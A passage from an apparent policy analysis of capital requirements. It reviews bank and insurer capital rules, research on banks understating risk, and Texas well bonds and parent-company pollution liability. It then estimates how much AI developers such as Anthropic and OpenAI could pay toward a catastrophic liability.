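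American regulators object to the models for similar reasons. *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (Bailey, 2026) summarises their complaints as sparse data, opacity, inconsistent results for similar banks, and incentives to choose models that lower the requirement. Bailey, who chairs a body that promotes its own way of measuring these risks, agrees with the regulators. He adds that a bank can check a model of trading losses against market prices every day, but severe operational losses are too rare for such frequent checks.

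### A formula based on size and past losses

In 2017 the Basel Committee replaced the models with a single formula. It starts with the business indicator, a measure of size built from a bank's income and expenses. The charge is 12% of the first €1bn of this indicator, 15% of the next €29bn and 18% of anything above €30bn. A bank with an indicator of €40bn has a charge of about €6.3bn (€0.12bn + €4.35bn + €1.8bn).

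A multiplier then adjusts this figure for the bank's losses over the previous ten years:

| Average annual losses | Multiplier | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €3.4bn |
| €0.42bn | 1.00 | €6.3bn |
| €0.84bn | 1.24 | €7.8bn |

Doubling the losses in the middle row raises the requirement by only 24%. Another €1bn penalty would raise it by about €0.4bn for the ten years that the penalty stayed in the record. That gives the owners a small reason to avoid penalties, on top of the €1bn itself.

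The adjustment has some empirical support. Bailey cites research by Federal Reserve staff in which past operational losses helped predict future ones, even among banks with similar finances. The number of past losses was a better predictor than their size. The researchers suggest that past losses reflect things that are hard to observe directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls. The adjustment works best for mishaps common enough to leave a record, because a bank that is careless about a once-in-a-century disaster may have no losses to report.

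Basel III also lets countries ignore past losses by fixing the multiplier at 1, and the European Union and Britain have done so.

### The 2026 American proposals

The largest American banks now calculate their capital requirements in two ways, and only the calculation based on their own models includes operational risk. For most of the very largest banks, the standard calculation gives the higher requirement, according to a summary published by Mondaq, so the operational risk charge has had little effect.

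The March 2026 plan would replace the models with an explicit charge for these banks, based on the business indicator. Haas, Aguggia and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, explain that risk-weighted assets for operational risk would equal 12.5 times the charge. A $6.3bn charge would therefore produce about $79bn of risk-weighted assets, and the 8% minimum for total capital would require the bank to hold $6.3bn against them.

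The new plan does not use past losses in this calculation. Under the 2023 plan, they could have raised a bank's requirement but never lowered it. Under the new plan, a bank that paid a $1bn penalty would lose $1bn of equity, but its requirement would stay the same.

The plan also cuts the contribution of investment management and similar services to the charge by 70%. Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm, says the reductions are for activities that have historically had lower operational risk, and that banks would average their figures over three years to smooth the results.

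The new charge would not make banks hold much more capital overall, because the Federal Reserve also plans to lower the operational losses it projects in its stress tests. Federal Reserve staff estimate in a memo, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), that the new risk calculations would raise the largest banks' common-equity requirements by 1.4%, and that lower stress-test losses for trading and operational risk would cut them by 4.3%. The staff expect little net change in the capital required for these two risks.

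Banks say some double counting would remain. A joint letter published by the Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents the largest American banks, calls for a uniform rate of 12%. For an indicator of 40bn, that would reduce the charge from 6.3bn under the Basel rates above to 4.8bn.

National Mortgage News reports that Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, doubts that regulators can measure operational risk accurately with a complex formula. Bailey illustrates the difficulty with two payment businesses of similar size and income. One has ageing systems and unresolved audit findings, while the other has modern systems and recently tested controls. A formula based on business volume may treat them alike.

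In *Easing capital rules will require banks to rediscover self-discipline*, Maya asks whether banks will hold enough capital for their operational risks once the formula stops rewarding better risk management. A size-based charge can still encourage care because it gives owners more to lose, as in the judgment-proof example. But a careful bank faces the same charge as a careless one of the same size, and either can reduce it only by doing less business.

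### One year in 200 without comparable years

Insurers can attach a meaning to a 1-in-200-year hurricane. They have more than a century of storm records and physical models that simulate storms nobody has yet seen. For a new technology, a few years without a disaster prove very little:

| True annual chance of a disaster | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60% |
| 1 in 200 | 95% |
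| 1 in 2,000 | 99.5% |

A company that has gone ten years without a disaster could belong in any of these rows. It would take about 600 disaster-free years, at a constant level of risk, to be 95% confident that the annual chance of a disaster was below 1 in 200.

Pooling the records of several companies helps only if their risks are similar and independent. Ten companies observed for ten years provide 100 company-years of data, but effectively fewer if they all use the same methods and could fail for the same reason. Frontier AI developers also release new models every few months, so much of their record concerns systems they no longer sell.

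Without data, an expert who puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 200 is expressing a degree of belief. The disaster seems to them about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 200. Such an estimate can be useful, particularly if the expert has forecast similar events accurately. But another expert may say 1 in 2,000, and the supervisor cannot quickly find out who is right. In the Value-at-Risk table above, the company would need $100bn under one estimate and nothing under the other.

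### Capital set by scenario

Supervisors can avoid part of this problem by specifying a disaster and requiring enough capital to survive it. Solvency II's standard formula does this for some man-made catastrophes. For fire, an insurer finds the 200-metre circle in which it insures the most property and assumes everything inside burns down. For marine insurance, one scenario is a collision involving a large tanker. The insurer needs to know what it has insured but does not have to estimate how often tankers collide. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, similarly makes its members estimate their losses from set disasters, including major cyber attacks.

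The Federal Reserve's stress test applies the same idea to a severe recession. Economists can estimate how unemployment affects loan repayments, but a recession scenario gives little indication of how large a lawsuit might be. Bailey notes that the Federal Reserve projects operational losses with a separate statistical model, which faces the same shortage of data.

Choosing a scenario also requires expert judgement. Supervisors have to decide how severe it should be, usually with advice from the companies that will have to hold the required capital. A 200-metre circle is easy to check, but its size depends on somebody's judgement of how far a fire or explosion might spread.

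Scenarios can also go out of date. A 1992 law based the capital requirements of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guaranteed much of America's mortgage debt, partly on a ten-year scenario that used the mortgage losses of the worst-hit region in the historical record. Both companies still met the requirement in March 2008. The government took them over that September, after house prices had fallen across the whole country, a worse disaster than the one in the scenario.

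### AIG in 2008

Even a well-chosen scenario for AIG's insurance subsidiaries would have missed much of the insurer's risk. State regulators applied risk-based capital rules to those subsidiaries, but another subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, promising to cover losses on loans and securities in return for a regular fee. By the end of 2007 it had sold such protection on more than $500bn of debt, including about $78bn of complex securities, many of them backed by American mortgages.

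These swaps resembled insurance, but the subsidiary was not a licensed insurer, and a federal law of 2000 had exempted most swaps from regulation. A licensed bond insurer making the same promises would have needed reserves and capital. The parent company, AIG, guaranteed the swaps, so its excellent credit rating took the place of capital. A federal agency that mainly supervised savings banks oversaw AIG because AIG owned one, but the agency did not require comparable reserves or capital.

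European banks bought most of AIG's swaps to lower their own capital requirements, since a loan guaranteed by AIG counted as safer. This moved risk from banks that had to hold capital against it to AIG, which did not have to.

AIG considered the risk remote. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the subsidiary's model gave 99.85% confidence that the safest layers of debt it protected would suffer no losses, even in a recession as bad as any since the Second World War. That confidence level is stricter than the Solvency II standard. But the model estimated eventual losses on the debt, and many of the contracts also required AIG to post cash collateral when the securities lost market value or its own credit rating fell. Both happened in 2008, and AIG ran out of cash.

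AIG reported about $96bn of equity at the end of 2007, but much of it was invested in insurance subsidiaries, where state rules limited how much cash the parent could withdraw. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85bn on 16 September 2008, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182bn. The government eventually recovered more than it had put in, and the banks that had bought protection from AIG on complex securities received full payment.

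Some of the trouble did arise inside AIG's regulated insurers. Its life insurance subsidiaries had lent out securities and invested much of the cash they received in mortgage-backed investments, which lost more than $20bn. State capital rules had not prevented that either. But those rules did not cover the swaps at all, and the insurers' capital ratios did not reflect what their parent had guaranteed. According to the NAIC, state regulators now also calculate capital for whole insurance groups.

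## Does putting more of the owners' money at risk reduce harm?

The capital rules didn't cover AIG's swaps, so its failure is weak evidence about how well such rules work on the risks they do cover. In theory, owners with more to lose take fewer dangerous risks and spend more on precautions. Economists have tested this on banks, and on oil producers and manufacturers, whose pollution harms people who have no contract with them.

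Most of these studies use a change in the rules that affected some companies but not others like them. Simply comparing companies with a lot of equity to companies with little is not enough, because a cautious bank may choose both more equity and safer loans, and a supervisor may demand more equity from a bank that seems dangerous.

### Bank equity and financial crises

*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) has the longest record, covering bank balance sheets in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013. The average ratio of equity to total assets, without risk weights, fell from about 30% in 1870 to less than 10% after the Second World War, and has stayed low since.

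The researchers then found that a country's ratio did not help to predict a banking crisis, either over the whole period or since the war. Rapid growth in lending was a much better predictor, and heavy reliance on funding other than deposits was also somewhat predictive. However, the ratio mattered a great deal once a crisis had begun. Economies whose banks had entered the crisis with more equity recovered faster because those banks could resume lending sooner.

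This finding doesn't fit the expectation that equity deters risk-taking, but it has several possible explanations. Depositors can bring down a solvent bank by all withdrawing their money at once. A national average can hide a few very weak banks. Investors and regulators may also insist on more equity when they see trouble coming, which would mask any protection the equity gave.

Most banking systems since the war have had equity below 12% of assets, the level above which the owners in the earlier example preferred safe loans. The modern record therefore can't show what a ratio of 20% or 30% would do. Many nineteenth-century banks had such ratios and crises still occurred, but those banks had no deposit insurance and less help from central banks. In some countries, shareholders also had to pay in more money if their bank failed, so the accounts understated what the shareholders could lose.

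The link between equity and faster recoveries is only a correlation, as is the Basel Committee's similar finding on lending after a crisis. Even so, the historical evidence that equity absorbs losses is stronger than the evidence that it prevents them.

### The European capital exercise of 2011

In October 2011, during the eurozone debt crisis, the European Banking Authority told 61 banks to raise their core tier 1 capital from 5% to 9% of risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012. Core tier 1 was an earlier version of today's common equity measure.

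The EBA picked the largest banks in each country until it had covered at least half of that country's banking sector. A medium-sized bank could therefore face the new requirement in a country with many small banks but not in a country with a few very large ones. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to compare banks of similar size that did and did not have to raise their capital ratios.

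*Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk, 2018) reports that the banks in the exercise raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison banks. Core tier 1 capital grew by 19% in both groups, so the difference came from a reduction in risk-weighted assets. The EBA had instead recommended that banks build capital by retaining profits, cutting bonuses and issuing shares.

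The likely reason is debt overhang. When a heavily indebted bank issues new shares, part of the benefit goes to its existing creditors, whose loans become safer. Shareholders pay for this benefit, so they would rather shrink the bank. Consistent with this explanation, banks with more subordinated debt, which is repaid after other debts if a bank fails, were more likely to cut assets.

The banks cut lending to companies and households. To separate this from a fall in demand for loans, the researchers looked at companies that borrowed from several banks. Banks in the exercise reduced their supply of loans to these companies by 17 percentage points relative to the comparison banks. Investment grew 6 percentage points less at companies that depended heavily on banks in the exercise than at other companies, and sales grew 5 points less. Unlisted companies, which have fewer other sources of money,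 accounted for the effect.

*Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by much of the same team, found that banks had also increased their reported capital without adding any equity. To calculate regulatory capital, a bank starts with its book equity, the equity in its accounts, and deducts items that would be worth little in a crisis. One such item is a deferred tax asset, which lets a bank pay less tax in the future, but only if it makes a profit.

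Suppose a bank has €12bn of book equity, deductions of €3bn and risk-weighted assets of €100bn. Its regulatory capital is €9bn, a ratio of 9%. If the government guarantees €1bn of the bank's deferred tax assets, the bank no longer has to deduct them and its ratio rises to 10%. The owners have put in no new money, and the taxpayer has taken on a possible loss. Without the guarantee, the bank would have had to shed €10bn of risk-weighted assets to reach 10% by shrinking. Some European governments provided such guarantees.

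For the average bank in the exercise, smaller deductions contributed more to the ratio than either new equity or lower risk-weighted assets:

| Source of the increase, 2010–2012 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Smaller deductions from book equity | 0.80 |
| Lower risk-weighted assets | 0.61 |
| Higher book equity | 0.60 |
| Total | 2.02 |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Without the smaller deductions, the banks' ratios would not have improved materially relative to similar banks outside the exercise. The 2019 paper used a different comparison method and put more weight on the reduction in assets. By either account, the requirement led owners to put little extra money at risk.

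The banks did not become visibly safer either. Bostandzic, Irresberger and colleagues (2022), in *Do Capital Requirements Make Banks Safer?*, examined risk measures that regulators do not use to set capital, many of them based on share prices. None improved, and several got worse, including estimates of how much capital each bank would lack in a market crash. These measures worsened mainly because the market value of the banks' shares fell.

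Bostandzic and colleagues concluded that the share price fell because the banks had become less profitable after cutting their assets. The fall would have been good news if shareholders had stopped expecting a government rescue, because the owners would then have been bearing more of the risk. But rating agencies' estimates of the chance of a rescue had not changed. The price of insuring the banks' debt against default also did not fall relative to other banks', though market measures of risk are disputed.

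The exercise gave banks only eight months, in the middle of a debt crisis, when issuing shares was especially unattractive. A slower increase in calmer times could work better. Mosk also points to the 2009 American stress test, in which regulators told banks how many dollars of new capital to raise, so they could not comply by shrinking. The European evidence is therefore mainly a reason not to set a ratio and let companies choose how to reach it.

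### Understating loan risk

If the regulator relies on a company's own risk estimates, the company can also lower its requirement by reporting less risk. In 2007, Germany began to let banks calculate risk weights for loans from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. Only the largest banks adopted this method, and supervisors approved it for one group of loans at a time, so for several years these banks' estimates affected the capital requirements for only some of their loans.

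Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this gradual introduction to compare banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same year. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two large banks, and only the first has moved its loan to the new method. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default within a year, regardless of the loan's terms, so their estimates should be about the same. On average, the estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected the capital requirement.

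The typical borrower had an estimated default probability of 0.38%. A reduction of 22–29% would lower that to about 0.3% and cut the capital the bank needs for the loan by roughly 12.5–17.5%.

The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, their required capital for these loans would have been €34.7bn (76%) higher. An unexpected recession could make honest estimates look too low, but it would have affected both banks' estimates for the same manufacturer. The banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans under the new method, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had reported.

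Banks understated risk most where they had the most to gain from it. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower default probabilities than other banks for the same borrower, and the link between required capital and actual losses was weakest where supervisors let banks estimate more of the inputs. The problem was worse among loans made after the reform, and Behn and colleagues did not find that banks lowered their risk estimates for old loans when these moved to the new method. Banks may have chosen borrowers whose risk their models underestimated, or stopped recording unfavourable impressions that the models did not require.

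The data cover one country up to 2012 and cannot prove what any banker intended, though intent may matter little to a regulator. The rule was meant to make banks hold more equity against riskier loans, but it partly did the opposite. Large banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the old method, and the loans they added required less capital than loans under the old rules, despite being at least as risky.

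### Understating trading risk

A bank's estimates of its trading risk are much easier to check, because the bank learns each day how much it has made or lost. Banks typically report the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, a daily version of the Value-at-Risk measure described earlier. If the estimates are accurate, a bank's losses should exceed them about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days.

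Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often this happened at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The average of 0.54 times a quarter was close to what the models implied, but it hid big changes:

| Period | Average per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

They then checked whether banks' losses exceeded their estimates more often after the banks lost equity. A bank that takes more trading risk should report a larger possible loss, but its actual losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100. If they exceed it more often when equity is low, the bank has probably understated its risk. After equity fell by one standard deviation, a typical change, a bank's losses exceeded its estimates 1.17 more times in the next quarter, more than double the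 average.

One possible innocent explanation is that the banks that lost the most equity in the financial crisis simply had the worst models. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. Supervisors treat a bank more strictly once its losses have exceeded its estimates five times in a year. A bank with four excess losses therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Model quality is unlikely to change suddenly between four and five, but banks just above the threshold exceeded their estimates almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just below it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered just 16 banks and few were near the threshold at any time.

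The penalty is weak. Under the rules of the period, a bank needed capital equal to at least three times its estimated ten-day loss, rising to four times if its losses exceeded its daily estimates ten or more times in a year. Suppose the correct estimate is $100m, so an honest bank needs $300m. A bank that reports $80m needs only $240m. If its trading results are normally distributed, its losses will exceed its daily estimates about eight times in a year, which will raise the multiplier to 3.75 and the requirement back to $300m. The bank will have held $60m less capital for a year with no punishment beyond closer supervision, and by then it may have recovered or found it easier to raise equity.

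Banks can do much of this without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the assumed holding period and the amount of past data used. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues found that banks' risk estimates responded less to recent swings in the stock market when a bank was short of equity.

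The owners most tempted to gamble are therefore also the most tempted to hide it, which strengthens the case for a backstop such as the leverage ratio.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

Underreporting exposes banks' creditors and deposit insurers to losses, but they have contracts with the banks. Harm from AI is more like an oil well polluting someone else's water.

A Texas operator must plug a well with cement after production stops, because an open well can leak oil and salty water into the ground. Plugging costs money and earns nothing. An operator with few assets can go bankrupt instead and leave the state to pay, which is a clear example of the judgment-proof problem.

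Texas used to let well operators avoid most of this risk by paying a modest fee instead of providing a financial guarantee. A 2001 law required every operator to provide a guarantee. Most bought a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a set amount if the operator does not plug its wells. The usual amounts were $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

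Unlike ordinary insurance, a surety bond leaves the cost with the operator, because the insurer can demand back whatever it pays out. That makes the insurer careful about whom it covers. Suppose an operator has ten wells, each costing $10,000 to plug, and other assets of only $20,000. Without a bond, it can walk away from the $100,000 bill and lose only the $20,000. An insurer that sold it a $25,000 bond might never be repaid, so it would ask for collateral, charge a high price or refuse. An operator with ample assets and a good record can buy the same bond cheaply.

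In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower tracked Texas operators through the change. About 5% of operators left the market soon after the requirement took effect. Those that left were mainly small and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Across all small companies, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production, while some expensive wells stopped producing.

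Closing one of those expensive wells is an improvement if the well makes money only because somebody else will pay to plug it.

The Texas evidence is the most encouraging for required financial guarantees. A company with 99 wells had to post a bond of only about $500 per well, far less than the cost of plugging one. The bonds still had a large effect, probably because small operators had little else to lose and because insurers screened them. For large companies, a $250,000 bond was trivial, and the state continued to rely on their other assets.

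The study does not isolate the effect of equity. A bond gives the state a source of money and subjects the operator to an insurer's scrutiny, much as compulsory insurance for fuel tanks does. Part of the improvement came from better operators replacing bad ones. This works when operators with poor safety records also have weak finances, as they did in Texas, but a company with strong finances can also be careless.

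### Pollution by subsidiaries

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), the economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied what happened when American law made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the operator of a contaminated site can be required to pay for its cleanup. Federal courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as the operator of its subsidiary's factory. In some parts of the country, a parent could be liable because it controlled the subsidiary.

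In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company was liable only if it had run the factory's operations itself or had abused the corporate form so badly that a court could disregard the separation between the two companies. Ordinary control of the subsidiary was not enough. The ruling gave parents new protection where courts had applied a broader test and changed little elsewhere.

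Akey and Appel compared the toxic emissions that factories reported to the Environmental Protection Agency before and after the ruling. Subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection increased their emissions by 5–9% relative to the others. The companies appear to have invested less in equipment and methods that reduce pollution, while their factories' output did not rise.

This is close to a direct test of the judgment-proof model. The physical danger did not change and the subsidiary was still liable, but its owners now had less of their other wealth at risk. The effect also varied with how close companies were to insolvency and how they paid their executives, which we would expect if companies respond to who keeps the gains and who bears the losses.

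The 5–9% increase is modest, but the ruling removed only part of the parent's liability. Environmental permits and the risk of losing the subsidiary's own assets still restrained the factories. The estimate also relies on self-reported emissions, so the true increase could be larger if the newly protected companies also became less careful about reporting.

For an equity requirement, the equity of the company that would be liable matters more than that of the whole group, unless the parent guarantees that company's debts to victims.

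### From frequent losses to rare catastrophes

Most of this evidence concerns losses that happen often enough for researchers to count them:

| Loss | How often it occurs |
|---|---|
| Trading losses above a bank's estimate | A few times a year at each bank |
| Loan defaults | Every year in any large group of borrowers |
| Toxic emissions | Continuously |
| Unplugged wells | Every year across the industry |
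| Banking crises | Once every few decades in each country |

Of the cases considered here, only banking crises are both rare and disastrous. Banks' equity predicted how well economies recovered from a crisis, but not whether one would occur. Even the finding about recovery is hard to apply to AI developers, because those economies recovered through renewed lending, which AI developers do not provide.

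The results from Texas and from the *Bestfoods* ruling apply better to AI developers in one respect. Owners responded to what they could lose even though the harm fell on outsiders and much of the bill would have arrived years after the company saved the money. But an oil operator knows that every well will eventually need plugging, while a developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard faces a small chance of an enormous bill. In the judgment-proof model, a 1% chance of losing $10bn counts the same as a certain loss of $0.1bn. Neither study tested whether executives weigh the two equally.

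Misreporting would probably be a worse problem than it was at banks if a developer's capital requirement depended on its own estimate of catastrophic risk. Banks understated loan risk even though defaults revealed the errors within a few years, and they understated trading risk even though losses revealed the errors within months. A developer that understated its chance of causing a disaster could go undetected for decades, and a penalty for excess losses would then come too late to matter.

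It would also be hard to learn from experience whether a requirement worked. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and a capital requirement halves that chance. The requirement would prevent an average of one catastrophe every 20 years. Yet the chance of no catastrophe in the first 20 years would be 37% with the requirement and 13% without it. A regulator would therefore have to look at what developers did differently, such as how much they spent on safeguards and which projects they abandoned.

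## How much could the owners of AI developers lose today?

A capital requirement changes little if a company's owners already have enough at stake to take precautions. Investors now value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1tn each, so a liability that would ruin most companies might do them little harm. But a disaster could cost an AI developer's owners far more than its victims could collect, so the owners may have good reason to take care even if the victims would go mostly unpaid.

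### Trout's $20bn test

In his December 2025 paper on insurance, Trout asked whether a sudden $20bn liability would bankrupt each of the main developers. His employer, the AI insurance company, did not fund the research. He chose $20bn because he estimates that it is the most accident cover any company can buy. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, and some companies combine several policies.

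Using figures from mid-2025, Trout thought bankruptcy extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each of which had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought it plausible for many start-ups, such as Mistral and Cohere, whose assets were mostly software, brands and their employees' knowledge. A bankrupt firm struggles to sell such assets, and employees in California can leave for a rival because state law voids contracts that forbid it. He was unsure about OpenAI, which probably lacked the cash. Its investors might have put in more money or rushed to sell.

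Trout considered xAI safer than other start-ups, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backed it. But limited liability protects Musk like any other shareholder, so victims could receive money from his fortune only if he chose to provide it.

Trout concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main distortion. He had previously argued that it was, but he now gives more weight to other pressures, such as the race for market share. He doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash. That is only an intuition about two unusual men, but it fits the earlier example, in which borrowing to fill a reserve did not increase what the owners could lose.

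### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Trout's figures put Anthropic's value at about $60bn and OpenAI's at $300bn. Both companies have grown enormously since:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Value, November 2026 | $1.1tn | $1.25tn |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6bn | $10.9bn (adjusted) |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of September | $131.8bn | Not published |

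The Anthropic column comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which draws on the company's prospectus for its first public share offering. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the figures are fairly reliable, although quarterly results are normally unaudited.

The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* takes the company's unaudited results from investor documents that *The Wall Street Journal* saw. The loss excludes $2.6bn of share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the valuation to unnamed sources.

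Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the offer price of $83 valued the company at $1.1tn, or about $1.5tn including shares it may still have to issue, and that the price closed at just over $97 on the first day. The company itself was due to receive about $79.4bn from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Its suppliers agreed to buy another $26bn of shares. Together with the cash Anthropic had in September, these sums come to about $237bn, before any spending since then. A $20bn liability would take less than a tenth of that, so Trout's doubts about Anthropic no longer apply.

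OpenAI would probably survive as well. Its adjusted losses in the second and third quarters were $21bn, and investors had agreed in March to put in $122bn. But those investors were funding losses that they expected to lead to profits. If OpenAI owed large damages, shareholders would be reluctant to put in new money because much of it would go to the victims. Heavily indebted banks avoid issuing shares for the same reason.

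xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised about $86bn in its own share offering in June. A start-up like Mistral, worth about $6bn in mid-2025, would still fail the test at that size.

The results would differ for a larger liability. Anthropic's cash would cover the $125bn of damage from Hurricane Katrina, but at the offer price all its shares are worth only 7% of the $16tn that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States.

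### Comparison with a bank

The example bank with $100bn of assets needed at most $5.7bn of equity under the risk-weighted rules and could borrow the rest. Anthropic had raised $141.1bn by the end of June 2026, mainly from investors who own shares or expect to, and still had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A developer funded this way could easily meet a bank's capital ratio.

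However, that ratio would be a poor measure of its ability to pay for a disaster. A bank cannot lose more on a loan than it has lent, so its largest losses depend on its assets. A developer with few assets, though, might cause as much harm as one with many. Suppose a developer has assets of $200bn and debts of $20bn, so that equity funds 90% of its assets. If it pays $150bn to its shareholders, equity still funds 60% of its assets, far more than at any large bank, but the equity available to absorb losses falls from $180bn to $30bn.

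Some of the investors' money is also in loans that they can exchange for shares. Anthropic's debt at the end of June consisted of $6.2bn of such loans, called convertible notes, from Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) that the notes entitle Amazon to shares worth about $153bn at the offer price. If a disaster made the shares worthless before the notes converted, Amazon would want its loan repaid instead and could compete with the victims for Anthropic's money.

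These notes are also why Anthropic reported a net loss of $104bn for the first nine months of 2026, although its operating loss was only about $1.3bn. As the company became more valuable, so did the right to exchange the notes for its shares. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, even though Anthropic paid no cash for it.

### Computing commitments as fixed obligations

Anthropic's largest obligations are contracts to buy or rent computing power. An opinion article in Common Dreams, written before the prospectus became public, put them at $518bn or more over the coming decade and called about 80% of that non-cancellable, but gave no source for either figure.

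The prospectus gives a higher total. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) cites a *New York Times* tally of up to $807bn in the October version. The version filed in November lists $895.4bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8bn due within a year. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a total of $900.9bn, about half of it due by the end of 2030. It also reports contracts worth $150bn–175bn that have no fixed amounts.

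It is less clear how much of this Anthropic could escape. From 2027 it can cancel a contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, but a $110bn contract with Amazon lasts until 2036. *The Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, reported from a draft that most of about $450bn in cloud-computing contracts could not be cancelled. That is consistent with the 80% figure but does not confirm it. The final bill could be lower because some contracts depend on how much computing capacity suppliers deliver, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

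Most commitments to buy computing in the future do not appear as debt on a developer's balance sheet, because the developer will receive something in return. They can still have the same effect as debt if the business shrinks. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100bn, computing costs of $60bn and other costs of $20bn, leaving a profit of $20bn. If revenue falls by a fifth and both costs stay the same, the profit disappears. If the developer could cut its computing costs by a fifth too, it would still earn $12bn.

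Anthropic is exposed to this risk because its customers mostly pay for what they use. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time. The company has warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Fixed contracts also make some precautions more expensive. According to the article in Common Dreams, they discourage a developer from pausing for safety reasons. If a third of Anthropic's computing went to training new models, a six-month pause in training would idle about $12bn of the computing due over the next year. Anthropic could use some of that capacity to serve customers, so the real cost would be lower. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to be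 confident that its systems are safe. The contracts make that promise more expensive to keep.

### Market value and collectable assets

Most of a fast-growing developer's market value reflects the profits investors expect in the future. Victims of a disaster the developer causes can benefit from those profits only if the business survives. In an American bankruptcy, they may receive shares in the reorganised company, as victims of Californian wildfires did when the electric utility PG&E left bankruptcy in 2020. An AI developer's business may be less likely to survive than PG&E's was. Californians still needed electricity after the fires, but an AI developer's customers can switch to a rival, and a government may forbid the developer to sell the model that caused the disaster.

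The table compares two cases for a hypothetical developer that has a market value of $1tn, causes $500bn of harm and is liable for all of it. In the first, the business closes, and in the second it survives at half its former value.

| | Before | Business closes | Business survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $150bn | $120bn | $120bn |
| Computers and buildings | $50bn | $20bn | $50bn |
| Software and expected future profits | $880bn | $30bn | $440bn |
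| Total | $1,080bn | $170bn | $610bn |
| Secured loans | $80bn | $80bn | $80bn |
| Left for everyone else | $1,000bn | $90bn | $530bn |

The victims can receive the full $500bn in cash and shares if the business survives, but if it closes they have to share $90bn with its suppliers. A bankrupt American company can usually abandon its contracts, but its suppliers can then claim their losses, minus what they can earn by selling the capacity to someone else. If the suppliers claim $200bn and rank equally with the victims, the victims receive five-sevenths of the $90bn, or about $64bn. That is 13% of what they are owed and about 6% of the company's former market value.

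The sum could be even smaller if the disaster affected the whole AI industry. Rival developers would then need less computing, so suppliers would find it harder to resell the capacity and would have larger claims of their own. Used AI computers would also sell for less.

Anthropic's contracts include several claims of this kind. Banks have offered it a $15bn credit line backed by guarantees and collateral, which the banks would release if two of the three main rating agencies rated its debt investment grade. Separate companies have borrowed to buy chips that Anthropic rents, in deals of $35bn and $63bn. Victims could not seize those chips because Anthropic does not own them.

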